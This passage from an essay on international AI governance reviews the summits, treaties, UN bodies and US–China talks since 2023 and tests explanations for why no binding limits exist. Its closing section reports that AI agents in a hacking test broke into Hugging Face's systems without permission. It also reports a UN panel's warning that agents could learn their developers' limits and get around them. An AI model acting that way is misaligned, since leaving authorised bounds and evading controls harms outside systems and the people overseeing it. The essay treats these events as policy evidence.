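| May 2024 | Seoul ministerial statement | 27 countries and the EU, without China | No | "Severe" risks, with thresholds to follow |
| Sept 2024 | Council of Europe convention opens for signature | The US, Britain, the EU and others | Yes, for those that ratify, once in force | Not its subject |
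| Feb 2025 | Paris summit statement | About 60 countries, including China, without the US or Britain | No | No specific measures |
| Aug 2025 | UN scientific panel and global dialogue | All UN members, without a vote | No | The panel can study it |
| Feb 2026 | New Delhi Declaration | More than 80 countries, including the US, Britain and China | No | No specific measures |
| 21 Sept 2026 | Call for Control of Frontier AI Models | Leaders from 20 states and the European Commission, then nine more countries | No | "Serious risks" and loss of control |
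| 25 Sept 2026 | US–China dialogue and incident channel | The US and China | No | "Risks" and "incidents", both undefined |
| 9 Nov 2026 | Paris call for AI safety and security | Six states and several companies | No | Loss of control |
| 21 Nov 2026 | New mandate for talks on autonomous weapons | The 128 members of a weapons convention | No | Weapons only |

### Four summits

Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The countries there agreed that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", deliberately or by accident. They promised to study the risks together and to respond with policies that each government would choose for itself. No participant publicly refused to sign. China's delegate, Vice-Minister Wu Zhaohui, stressed that all countries, whatever their size, have an equal right to develop and use AI. Russia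 did not take part.

Ministers who met in Seoul in May 2024 named two severe dangers: a model that helps somebody make chemical or biological weapons, and a model that escapes human oversight. They also agreed to work, in time for the next summit in Paris, on thresholds above which a model's risks would be unacceptable without safeguards. China attended but did not sign. Sixteen companies, one of them Chinese, made a separate voluntary promise not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below limits they would set themselves.

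The Paris summit of February 2025 produced no such thresholds. France had widened the agenda to include jobs, energy use and access to the technology, and about 60 countries signed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. The United States and Britain refused to sign, for nearly opposite reasons. A British government spokesperson said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not properly address national security. The American vice-president, JD Vance, told the summit that excessive regulation could kill a transformative industry just as it was taking off.

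India hosted the fourth summit in New Delhi in February 2026. Both countries that had refused to sign in Paris signed the declaration there, along with China and dozens of others. The declaration is mainly about spreading the benefits of AI, and its initiatives are explicitly voluntary and non-binding, which reportedly helped persuade the two holdouts to sign. The American position had not softened, and Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the summit that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI.

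China and the United States each signed three of the four summit texts, but not the same three. The first is the only text that mentions catastrophic harm and that both countries signed.

### A treaty on human rights

The only treaty devoted to AI came from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states that is separate from the EU. It adopted the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence in May 2024 and opened it for signature that September. The United States, Britain, Israel and the EU were among the first to sign. Canada and Japan followed in 2025.

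Members of the convention must make sure that AI systems respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law throughout their use. They must assess risks, give people a way to challenge decisions, and consider whether some uses call for a ban or a moratorium. An uncontrollable model might well fall under these duties, but the convention sets no technical limits and has no inspectors. It also exempts national defence and lets members exempt activities that protect their national security. During the talks, governments disagreed about whether the convention should cover companies, and the United States reportedly wanted to leave them out by default. The final text requires each member to address risks from private companies, either by applying the convention's duties to them or by taking other measures.

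The convention enters into force about three months after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three members of the Council of Europe. In the first year more than a dozen governments signed, but none ratified.

### Two UN bodies

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created two bodies on AI, neither of which can make rules: the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's 40 experts serve in a personal capacity and write reports on the opportunities, risks and effects of non-military AI. The reports may inform policy but not prescribe it. The Dialogue brings together governments and other interested groups, and its first two meetings are planned for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027.

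The Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote, but the following month Kratsios told the Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. In February 2026 the Assembly appointed the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate and said that AI governance was not for the UN to dictate.

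China, by contrast, supports a leading role for the UN. In July 2025 it proposed a new world organisation for AI cooperation, possibly based in Shanghai. China's proposals give much more space than Western ones to helping poorer countries get access to AI.

By September 2026, the scientific panel was warning that existing safeguards were "unravelling", after a summer in which AI agents had broken into outside systems. *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026), a response from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for tighter controls on AI, describes what followed at that week's General Assembly. Secretary-General António Guterres called for the "responsible pacing" of AI. President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern it. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face then briefed the Security Council and asked for common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents.

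### The September call

On 21 September 2026, at the start of the same UN week, the leaders of Norway and Finland launched a joint statement on frontier AI. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) contains the text and the names of the 22 original signatories. Two are Finnish and one is the President of the European Commission, so the signatories represented 20 states, including Australia, Canada, Germany, Spain, Singapore, South Africa, Kenya, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates.

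The leaders wrote that the rapid development of frontier models "poses serious risks to safety and security if not appropriately managed". They did not mention extinction or catastrophe, but they did say that AI must remain under human control, and they made three requests:

- Companies should have their models tested before release and give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks.
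- Governments should coordinate their standards and share reports of serious safety incidents.
- UN members should explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and call states together when a model crosses a capability threshold.

The last request is the most ambitious that so many governments have made about frontier AI, but it is only a request to explore the idea. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) pointed out that the call is not binding, does not create an agency and leaves the thresholds undefined. The leaders also asked for "mandatory" testing without saying who would make it mandatory. They did not ask for AI development to slow down, although several heads of AI companies had asked for this earlier that month.

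The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India were missing from the list at the launch, according to The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026). Only the United States had a clear public objection. Two days before the launch, Trump had vowed not to allow the "destruction" of the AI industry. The absence of the others is harder to interpret because France and Britain, for instance, both supported more international work on AI safety that autumn.

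Nine more countries signed soon afterwards. The Independent Singapore's *AI incident reporting is one way for countries to strengthen safety cooperation* reported that the Norwegian and Finnish leaders held an online meeting on 28 October to discuss what to do next. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, suggested that interested countries start with a trial of incident reporting. He compared it to aviation, where investigators study near misses as well as crashes, and said that it would build confidence before states moved to a wider framework. A trial would be a much smaller step than a new institution, and willing states could take it without the rest.

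The EU's position is not quite settled. The President of the Commission had signed a September call for a possible new institution. But in early October the Commission's head of technology policy, Henna Virkkunen, told Reuters that the EU's AI Act was sufficient to address the risks from rogue AI systems, according to Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026). The Act requires developers that sell the most capable models in the EU to assess and reduce serious risks, including loss of control. Virkkunen may have meant only that the EU needed no further law of its own. If she meant that no further international rules were necessary, her view would be hard to reconcile with the September call, since the Act does not apply to a model that a company tests or uses only outside the EU. A few days after she spoke, about 400 scientists asked for an international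 body to set standards for containing advanced AI systems and to keep a register of security incidents.

### The Paris call

France's president, Emmanuel Macron, then organised his own declaration. On 9 November 2026, Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway backed a "Paris call for AI safety and security", together with ten AI companies according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, or seven according to another report. All of these states except France had signed the September call at its launch, and Finland and Norway had started it.

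Unlike the September call, this one includes promises by companies. Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among those that agreed to allow some independent testing, to warn others early about dangers and to have ways of shutting a model down. The tests are meant to cover malicious use and loss of control, and the less sensitive results will go into a public directory. But *International security of the AI* (Libnanews, 2026) notes that the French presidency announced no timetable or penalties. Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments did not sign.

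Britain and Japan described somewhat different approaches at the meeting. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, offered the expertise of Britain's AI Security Institute and said that AI would be a leading priority of the country's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, supported closer cooperation on assessing risks but stressed that states could choose different ways of monitoring models. Burnham's plan may meet resistance because the United States has asked the G20 not to govern AI.

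### The United States and China

Officials from the United States and China, the two countries with the most advanced AI industries, held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, President Biden and President Xi Jinping affirmed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The affirmation appears in official accounts of their meeting and is not part of a treaty.

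Two years later, the United States and China returned to AI in trade talks. Neither government explicitly mentioned technology in its account of the Trump–Xi summit in Beijing in May 2026, according to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*. In September, however, trade negotiators meeting in the United States held what China's commerce ministry called the first dialogue on AI under that process, Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported. American officials proposed a system for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents that threatened national security.

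Trump and Xi took this up when they met in Washington a few days later. On 25 September, the White House announced that the two countries had established a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, and would set up a channel for communicating about incidents. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for artificial intelligence. Berkowitz (2026) observed in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other.

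The American government was careful to limit what it had agreed to. Kratsios wrote that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" and that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme of control" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). China was warmer, calling dialogue with the United States an "important pathway" for advancing AI.

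The White House had promised the next exchange "by November 2026". The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) took this to mean the two presidents' planned meeting in Shenzhen, where China was hosting a summit of Asia-Pacific economies. Shortly before he left for China, the American Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, also said that the two sides would advance the dialogue in Shenzhen. He expected them to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and to discuss how to keep human judgement in control, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

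Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November, so in that sense the exchange took place on time. Neither government appears to have announced a separate session of the Dialogue that month, with its own delegations and agenda, so it is unclear whether the Dialogue itself has met since the leaders created it.

The meeting's most definite result on AI was an oral agreement. Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). This goes further than the 2024 understanding, which covered only nuclear weapons. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that the agreement was not in any written statement released after the talks. The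 word "major" is also vague. Chinese state media reported more generally that Xi told Trump they should work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control.

China's account also included a promise of greater cooperation on AI, but the leaders announced no major breakthrough, as The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported. Days earlier, the American government had tightened restrictions on China's access to AI technology, and China had threatened to respond. In Shenzhen, Trump repeated that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, but added that "we have to watch it".

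### Autonomous weapons

Governments have been discussing autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a further human decision, for longer than any other danger from AI. Most such weapons are not a global catastrophic risk in themselves, but the talks have a substantial history and a forum that can produce a treaty.

That forum is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers through separate protocols. Its members, who decide by consensus, agreed in 2013 to hold informal meetings on autonomous weapons, and these began in May 2014. They set up a formal group of government experts in 2016, and it first met in 2017.

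In 2019 the members endorsed eleven guiding principles, including that the existing laws of war apply to autonomous weapons and that humans remain responsible for decisions to use them. In 2021 many states asked to start negotiating a treaty, but others refused, and the talks continued as before. The United States offered a non-binding code of conduct instead, while Russia argued that existing law was enough. China has said since 2018 that it supports banning the use of fully autonomous weapons, but it defines them narrowly, as weapons that nobody can stop once they are launched.

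In 2023 the members told the expert group to work out the elements of an "instrument" by the end of 2026, "without prejudging its nature". This wording let states discuss what the rules should be while still disagreeing about whether they should be binding.

Supporters of a treaty also turned to the UN General Assembly, as supporters of the Arms Trade Treaty had done. In December 2024 the Assembly voted 166 to 3 to hold further consultations on autonomous weapons, with Belarus, North Korea and Russia against. Russia argued that the CCW was the right place for the subject. In November 2025 the Assembly's disarmament committee approved a similar resolution, and the United States and Israel joined the states voting against. Neither resolution obliges any state to restrict its weapons.

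The expert group finished its work in September 2026 with a report that every member accepted. More than 70 states then declared themselves willing to begin negotiating a binding treaty at the CCW's review conference in November, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons* (2026). Austria's foreign minister, Beate Meinl-Reisinger, said the time for discussing where action was needed had passed. Nigeria's defence minister, Christopher Musa, argued that rules would also have to assure states that restraint would not harm their legitimate security interests.

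Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama formally proposed negotiations before the conference, and by the time it met nearly 100 states wanted binding rules. During the week, Russia's objections about procedure led to several formal meetings being cancelled. Delegates negotiated until after 4 a.m. on the last night, and on 21 November all the members agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. They did not commit to making it binding, although Guterres had hoped for a binding agreement by the end of 2026.

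Campaigners blamed Russia and the United States for blocking stronger language, according to the Associated Press report *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (BNN Bloomberg, 2026). *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (The News International, 2026) also names Israel as an opponent of binding rules. The Associated Press does not mention Israel's opposition, but it is consistent with Israel's vote in the General Assembly committee a year earlier. The American refusal came two days after the Shenzhen meeting, where Trump had agreed with Xi, by Bessent's account, that humans should always be involved in such decisions.

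The conference's Swiss chair, Julien Thoeni, called the new mandate a "concrete result" that would help states decide which autonomous weapons to ban and which to regulate. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, called it a significant achievement but accepted that people could see the glass as half empty. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, whose country had wanted negotiations to start immediately, said that technology was moving faster than diplomacy. If the members meet the new deadline, they will have an accord 14 years after their first meeting on the subject, but they will still have to decide whether it is binding.

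## How well the explanations fit the delay on AI

Three years after the Bletchley summit, no treaty limits frontier AI, and no body of states has a mandate to negotiate one. Whatever is holding governments back therefore does so before they start negotiating a text. Stanford University's AI100 project concluded on 10 November 2026 that international talks on AI safety had brought no progress, according to Kommersant's *Пятилетний цикл переговоров по безопасности ИИ не принес прогресса* (2026). The project's panel called the summits, treaties and declarations fragmentary and criticised the declarations for having no legal force.

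Three years is arguably not slow. Getting from the first warning to a mandate for talks took seven years for ozone and ten for pandemics. Serious attention to the most advanced AI models also began only in about 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, according to *Architecture Without an Architect* (Chesterman, 2026), a review essay by a law professor in Singapore.

This reply assumes that AI develops about as fast as earlier dangers did. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, argue that AI may soon compress a century of technological progress into a decade, while people and institutions work no faster than before. They compare this to living through the last hundred years awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. As one example, they note that the US Food and Drug Administration must announce certain meetings at least 15 days ahead, a rule that may have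 helped to delay a key meeting on a COVID-19 vaccine until almost a month after the trial results. Treaty-making has many more such waiting periods.

If states agreed on a mandate at the start of 2027, limits would be in force in 2034 at the pace of the ozone talks, or in 2041 at the pace of the climate talks. Whether governments are late depends on when the danger arrives, which nobody can predict with confidence.

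### If the danger is near, waiting should stop

MacAskill and Moorhouse noted that in February 2025 the typical forecast on the forecasting website Metaculus for the first "general AI system" was mid-2030. By July 2026 the date listed on the site was October 2032. MacAskill and Moorhouse claim only "a serious chance" of AI far smarter than humans within the coming decade. These are forecasts of capability, not catastrophe, and a system could be dangerous well before it reached those levels.

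The date matters because a present-biased government may act on a near danger but put off acting on a distant one. Suppose a treaty places a burden of 4 on a government and brings a benefit of 100 if it is in force when a dangerous system arrives. Each year of delay leaves one more year uncovered, so the expected loss from a year's delay is 10 if the government thinks arrival is equally likely in each of ten years, and 2 if it spreads arrival over fifty. By the condition given earlier, a government with β at 0.5 signs now only if that loss is more than 4. It would therefore sign now on the ten-year forecast and wait on the fifty-year one, while an unbiased government would sign now on either.

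Present bias can explain the delay if ministers believe the danger is distant, but explains it less well if they believe it is close. What they believe is hard to establish. Chatham House, a British institute for international affairs, says that AI is a peripheral concern to decision-makers and that the costs of failing to govern it are poorly understood, though it expects attention to grow within two years. Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, wrote in Persuasion in June 2026 that most policymakers were not taking the danger seriously. Campaigners have a motive to believe this, but experts surveyed by Ebner, Jamal and colleagues for *Mitigating Catastrophic AI-Risks*, a student research report, similarly named a lack of political priority among the main barriers to acting early.

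By September, worries about catastrophic risk had put AI at the top of the agenda for Trump and Xi's meeting, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). Yet Mesazhi's *Njëzet vende propozojnë një organ mbikëqyrës global* reported that both governments had rejected calls to slow development for safety. If they had merely been putting off a sacrifice, greater urgency should have made them more willing to make it. They did agree to talk more, which requires little of them now.

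If rivalry explains the delay instead, urgency can make the leading states less willing to accept limits, because the closer a decisive technology seems, the more a state expects to gain by developing it first. Their behaviour in 2026 fits this explanation better than present bias, although it would also fit if both governments privately expected the danger to arrive late or not at all.

There is some evidence of postponement in the strict sense. The risk thresholds that ministers in Seoul promised to work on did not appear at the next summit, in Paris, and the talks on autonomous weapons have a new deadline of 2028. Both resemble the earlier example of a government that keeps promising to sign next year. But the American presidency changed hands between the two summits, which could also explain the missing thresholds. In the weapons talks, much the same few states objected each time, and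 they were the ones with the most to lose. A bias shared by all governments would not explain that pattern.

### Waiting for better evidence

Another defence of delay is that the danger is too uncertain for a treaty. The UN's scientific panel did not predict that AI would eventually escape control in any serious way, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *20多国发联合声明 吁对前沿AI设具约束力安全措施*. Joelle Barral, a panel member who works at Google DeepMind, said that scientists should establish what we can and cannot know, and that spreading fear does little good. Chatham House adds that states cannot negotiate without a shared basic assessment of the risk, and that companies own most of the technical tests that could support one.

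Chesterman recalls a dilemma that David Collingridge described in 1980. Regulating a technology early is easy, but regulators do not yet know what to regulate, and by the time they know more, regulating it is harder. The supporters of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* think the difficulty of acting late is the more pressing problem for AI, because many experts expect human control to become harder to exert in the coming years.

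A government that was really waiting for evidence would try to collect it, and the American record of doing so is weak. Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco* puts the annual budget of the main American agency for testing AI at $15 million, compared with almost $90 million for its British counterpart, although American developers released 59 notable models in 2025 and British developers released one. No American federal law requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government, and bills on the subject have stalled in Congress.

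Uncertainty is also a poor reason to avoid a duty to report incidents, because the reports would reduce the uncertainty and governments could repeal the duty. The experts Ebner and colleagues consulted placed incident reporting and a common vocabulary of risks among the most feasible forms of near-term cooperation, partly because these need not reveal sensitive details.

### Which status quo?

Status quo bias predicts nothing about AI until somebody decides what the existing arrangement is. There are at least three candidates.

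| What officials take as the status quo | What the bias would make them resist |
|---|---|
| States are free of international rules on AI | A treaty |
| AI keeps improving at its recent pace | A pause or a cap on capability |
| People control the systems they use | Releasing systems that might escape control |

The same official could hold all three and feel pulled in opposite directions. Politicians on each side seem to choose the starting point that suits them. According to VOA, President Trump vowed in Shenzhen not to permit rules that would "destroy the tremendous potential of this technology". He was treating future growth as something his country already has and could lose. The leaders who signed the September call wrote that AI must remain under human control, which presented their proposal as a way to keep what exists. Because the choice of starting point can be a tactic, we cannot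 infer officials' biases from their speeches.

An experiment would be more informative. Researchers could show officials the same draft treaty, describing it to some as preserving present limits on what AI systems do and to others as imposing new limits on companies, and see whether the description changed their responses.

The domestic record fits poorly with the most natural version of the explanation, that governments are attached to the absence of rules. In January 2025 the Biden administration introduced controls on exporting the weights (the numbers that make a trained model work) of certain advanced models. The Trump administration declined to enforce these controls and moved to rescind them, as Chesterman recounts, but kept and adapted controls on advanced chips. In 2026 the company Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from wide release because of the model's skill at cyberattacks.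 By Miotti's account in Persuasion, the Trump administration then set up voluntary reviews of models before release, and later used export controls to bar foreign nationals from two models. China has also built an extensive set of AI regulations.

Both governments are therefore willing to change their own rules, but they resist letting other states decide what those rules are. A government could hold that view after careful thought. Status quo bias might still slow a ministry that never considers the question, but as of 2026 both Washington and Beijing have considered it.

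### Biases in judging the danger

Some researchers have looked for bias at an earlier stage, in how people judge the risk itself. Critch, an AI researcher, listed relevant biases for a 2018 paper and later published the list as *Cognitive Biases Contributing to AI X-risk*. Critch chose effects that had held up when other psychological findings were failing to replicate. The list includes people's tendency to overestimate their control over events, which a review of 53 experiments examined. People also value public goods at nearly the same amount when the stakes grow by orders of magnitude, and they expect to suffer less than their peers from many common misfortunes. They grow fonder of whatever they see often. They also stick with failing projects, and software teams seem especially prone to this.

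Critch writes about developers who must judge whether a powerful system is safe to deploy. A team that has worked with a model for a year may trust it too much. The list could help explain why a company takes a risk, but explaining why a government refuses a treaty would require a further argument.

In a 2025 review in *AI and Ethics*, Davies and Roy-Stang also cover policymakers and the public. They note that researchers have named more than 200 biases, many of which overlap, and have not agreed on how to sort them. They discuss the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. Nobody can remember a human extinction, so people may underrate the chance of one, but people who have just watched a film about killer robots may overrate the danger. Because the direction of the error depends on what people have seen, the heuristic does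 not by itself predict too little action.

The review proposes tests but reports no results from them. In one, researchers would ask people to recall their first, latest and intermediate encounters with the idea of advanced AI and rate each from negative to positive. They would then check whether the first and latest ratings best predicted what those people think today. This would show something about how opinions form, but explaining the delay would also require knowing whether the bias was stronger where governments did less, which the test would not measure.

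The 2026 incidents gave officials a vivid example, and the leaders behind the September call used it. The availability heuristic predicts this response, but someone weighing the evidence properly would have responded in the same way. Officials also drew different conclusions from the same event. While the UN panel treated the July break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as a sign that existing safeguards were failing, the American Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, blamed the company's management, Lianhe Zaobao reported. How officials interpreted the event seems to have mattered more than how easily they could recall it.

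### Two states and a few firms

Diffusion of responsibility should be strongest where many actors could help equally well and none stands out. Frontier AI is close to the opposite case, because a few actors dominate it. Chatham House notes that the United States and China together spend more on AI than the rest of the world, and Chesterman notes that a small number of firms control the chips, cloud services and models. Ministers in Washington or Beijing can therefore hardly expect a smaller country to deal with the problem for them.

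The countries with the best excuse to leave the matter to others acted least like bystanders. Most of the states behind the September call have no leading AI developer, and several could have said that the problem belonged to the two largest powers. Signing required little of them, so it is weak evidence that they would make sacrifices. It is better evidence against the idea that being in a large group weakens everyone's sense of responsibility.

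Self-interest explains the pattern more easily. A country with no frontier models would give up little by accepting limits on them. Chesterman reports the same pattern in the talks on autonomous weapons, where states more able to deploy the weapons have tended to be less willing to make even non-binding commitments. The fit is imperfect, since Japan, India and South Korea also stayed out of the September call at first. Chatham House suggests that countries without frontier companies might hesitate because they fear losing access to American or Chinese technology.

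The number of parties does not seem to be the main obstacle even among companies. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) reported in *AISN #82* that Anthropic and OpenAI came close earlier in 2026 to agreeing to stress-test each other's public models. Diffusion of responsibility in a large group cannot explain why two firms that know each other well did not reach an agreement.

Responsibility may instead get lost between governments and companies. The six companies that signed a White House accord in September 2026 promised internal controls, a safety team, independent audits and a board committee to follow up on problems. The accord creates no enforceable federal requirements, according to IANS's *US AI primacy strategy faces oversight gap*. The accord leaves most testing to the companies, while several of their leaders have asked governments for common rules. In China, Delo describes supervision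 as split among the internet regulator, two other ministries, the state planning commission and other agencies, some of which lack the technical skill to examine an advanced model.

Chesterman finds a similar vagueness in academic writing. The essay discusses Matthijs Maas's book on the global governance of AI, which uses the word "we" more than 400 times without making clear who should act. If unclear responsibility were the problem, naming a responsible agency in each country would help, but it would do little about a government that knows it is responsible and has decided not to act.

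### What the leading states object to

If rivalry and bargaining explain the delay, the objections should come from the states with the most at stake and concern relative power. Much of the record fits this prediction. According to Chatham House, the United States hosts many of the largest AI companies and sees no reason to restrain them through a treaty when it can regulate them at home. China, it says, cannot accept checks that would give outsiders access to confidential model weights and training methods. The institute concludes that an enforceable agreement is politically untenable for both countries at present.

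The AI100 panel reached a similar view. Kommersant reported that the panel criticised both governments for treating AI as a contest they must win, and thought rules on the risks would be possible only if the two cooperated.

Daniel Remler, who coordinated AI policy in an office of the US State Department from 2023 to 2025, considers it a fantasy to separate safety talks from the competition between the United States and China. Arab 48's *تقرير* (2026) summarises his argument in *Foreign Affairs*. He argues that China used the talks to present American export controls as the main obstacle to cooperation, and offered developing countries technology and training through its new World AI Cooperation Organization, which has 37 members. Remler is not a neutral witness, and he wants the United States to treat the dialogue as part of the competition too. But China's demand for openness, which he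 takes to mean access to American chips, is what one would expect from a holdout, since it gives the United States something to concede in exchange for progress on safety.

The American position fits the bargaining model less well. A holdout wants an agreement on better terms, but the United States has not said what terms for a global agreement it would accept. It may prefer to have no agreement. If so, under the mutual-benefit baseline, the lack of an agreement is not a delay until someone can offer terms that are better for Washington than having none.

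The United States may be holding back because it distrusts international organisations, and not only because of its rivalry with China. Chatham House notes that it has also withdrawn from climate agreements, human rights bodies and the WHO. Fear of losing a race does not easily explain its vote against the members of the UN's scientific panel, because the panel cannot make rules. The United States has also agreed with China on a dialogue and an incident channel, although China would be the hardest partner if rivalry were the only concern. A government that distrusted international organisations would find such bilateral deals easier. President Alexander Stubb of Finland appears to have concluded that this distrust matters. He told Politico that he would prefer a new body within the UN, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, but wanted to leave open whether it belonged to the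 UN so that nobody rejected the idea merely because of that connection (Enikos' *AI*).

Offering China a treaty that does not require inspections could test its objection to them. Miotti argues that states could monitor the industry from outside, because one Taiwanese company makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips, one Dutch company builds the machines for making them, and large data centres are visible from space. The Federation of American Scientists, a research group, followed the construction of a large data centre in the United Arab Emirates with freely available satellite pictures. Such pictures cannot show which model a data centre is training, so outside monitoring would be better suited to enforcing a limit on computing power than a limit on what models can do. Miotti also expects smaller and more efficient hardware to make monitoring harder within years. If China still refused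 a treaty that relied on outside monitoring, secrecy was probably not its main concern.

Industry pressure adds to the difficulty. Chesterman observes that companies increasingly accept regulation in theory while opposing each specific proposal. According to Chatham House, France and Germany lobbied to weaken the EU's requirements for general-purpose models because they feared for their competitiveness. Digital companies' reported spending on lobbying in Brussels rose by more than 50 per cent in four years. This pressure may help explain why governments with no hope of winning the AI race have also been cautious.

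### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test of their hacking ability. Agents are programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, and these had no permission to leave the test. Agents entered outside systems at least one other time that summer. The UN's panel concluded that such agents could come to understand the limits their developers set and find ways around them. It recommended several layers of protection, as in aviation and nuclear power, including restricted tools, activity logs and a way to cut an agent off.

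Chatham House expects that lasting rules for AI may come only after a crisis, once the political harm from inaction clearly outweighs the drawbacks of coordination. Chesterman agrees that major changes to international institutions have needed a crisis, and points to the world wars that preceded the League of Nations and the United Nations. The July incident was a small test of this claim. To judge the result, we need to separate governments' responses to it from what they were already doing.

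| | Under way before the July incident | In the following months |
|---|---|---|
| United States and China | Official AI talks had resumed in May | A dialogue and an incident channel |
| American government | Voluntary reviews of models before release | A voluntary accord with companies, and a task force working on incident reporting |
| United Nations | The scientific panel and the Global Dialogue already existed | The panel's findings on the incident, and the September call |
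| China's domestic rules | An extensive set of AI regulations | The internet regulator called for safety tests, and officials discussed limits on releases with companies |

Diplomacy on AI was already busy before anyone could have reacted to the incident. Within about six weeks that summer, the G7 invited the heads of AI companies to its leaders' meeting at Évian, and the UN brought its members to Geneva for the first session of the Dialogue, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US China divide*. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Schuler and colleagues, 2026) already described a growing summit series with future hosts in place. The September dialogue between Trump and Xi might well have happened without the incident, because their officials had been talking since May.

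The September call has the clearest connection, because it cites the break-in. Even that call did not propose a pause or a slowdown. Nothing in the right-hand column created a new international duty, whereas two treaties followed Chernobyl within five months.

Supporters of the crisis theory can answer that the incident was too minor. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that deadly mistakes with military AI would recur until a catastrophic one forced everybody to reconsider. That may be true, but the theory cannot be proved wrong if its supporters can dismiss every shock that doesn't lead to a treaty as too small. The theory would be more useful if they said beforehand how much harm should be enough to produce one. Five months is also a short time, and governments may still act on what they learned.

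The way officials assigned blame probably also limited the response. Bessent said a company's managers were at fault, and the natural remedy for that is domestic. But if the panel is right that the usual safeguards are failing, every country with advanced models has the same problem.

Governments responding to Chernobyl also had ready-made guidelines on reporting accidents, while AI had no equivalent in July 2026. The incident channel between the United States and China is the closest substitute, but Delo points out that neither government could count on its own companies to give it the information it would need to share.
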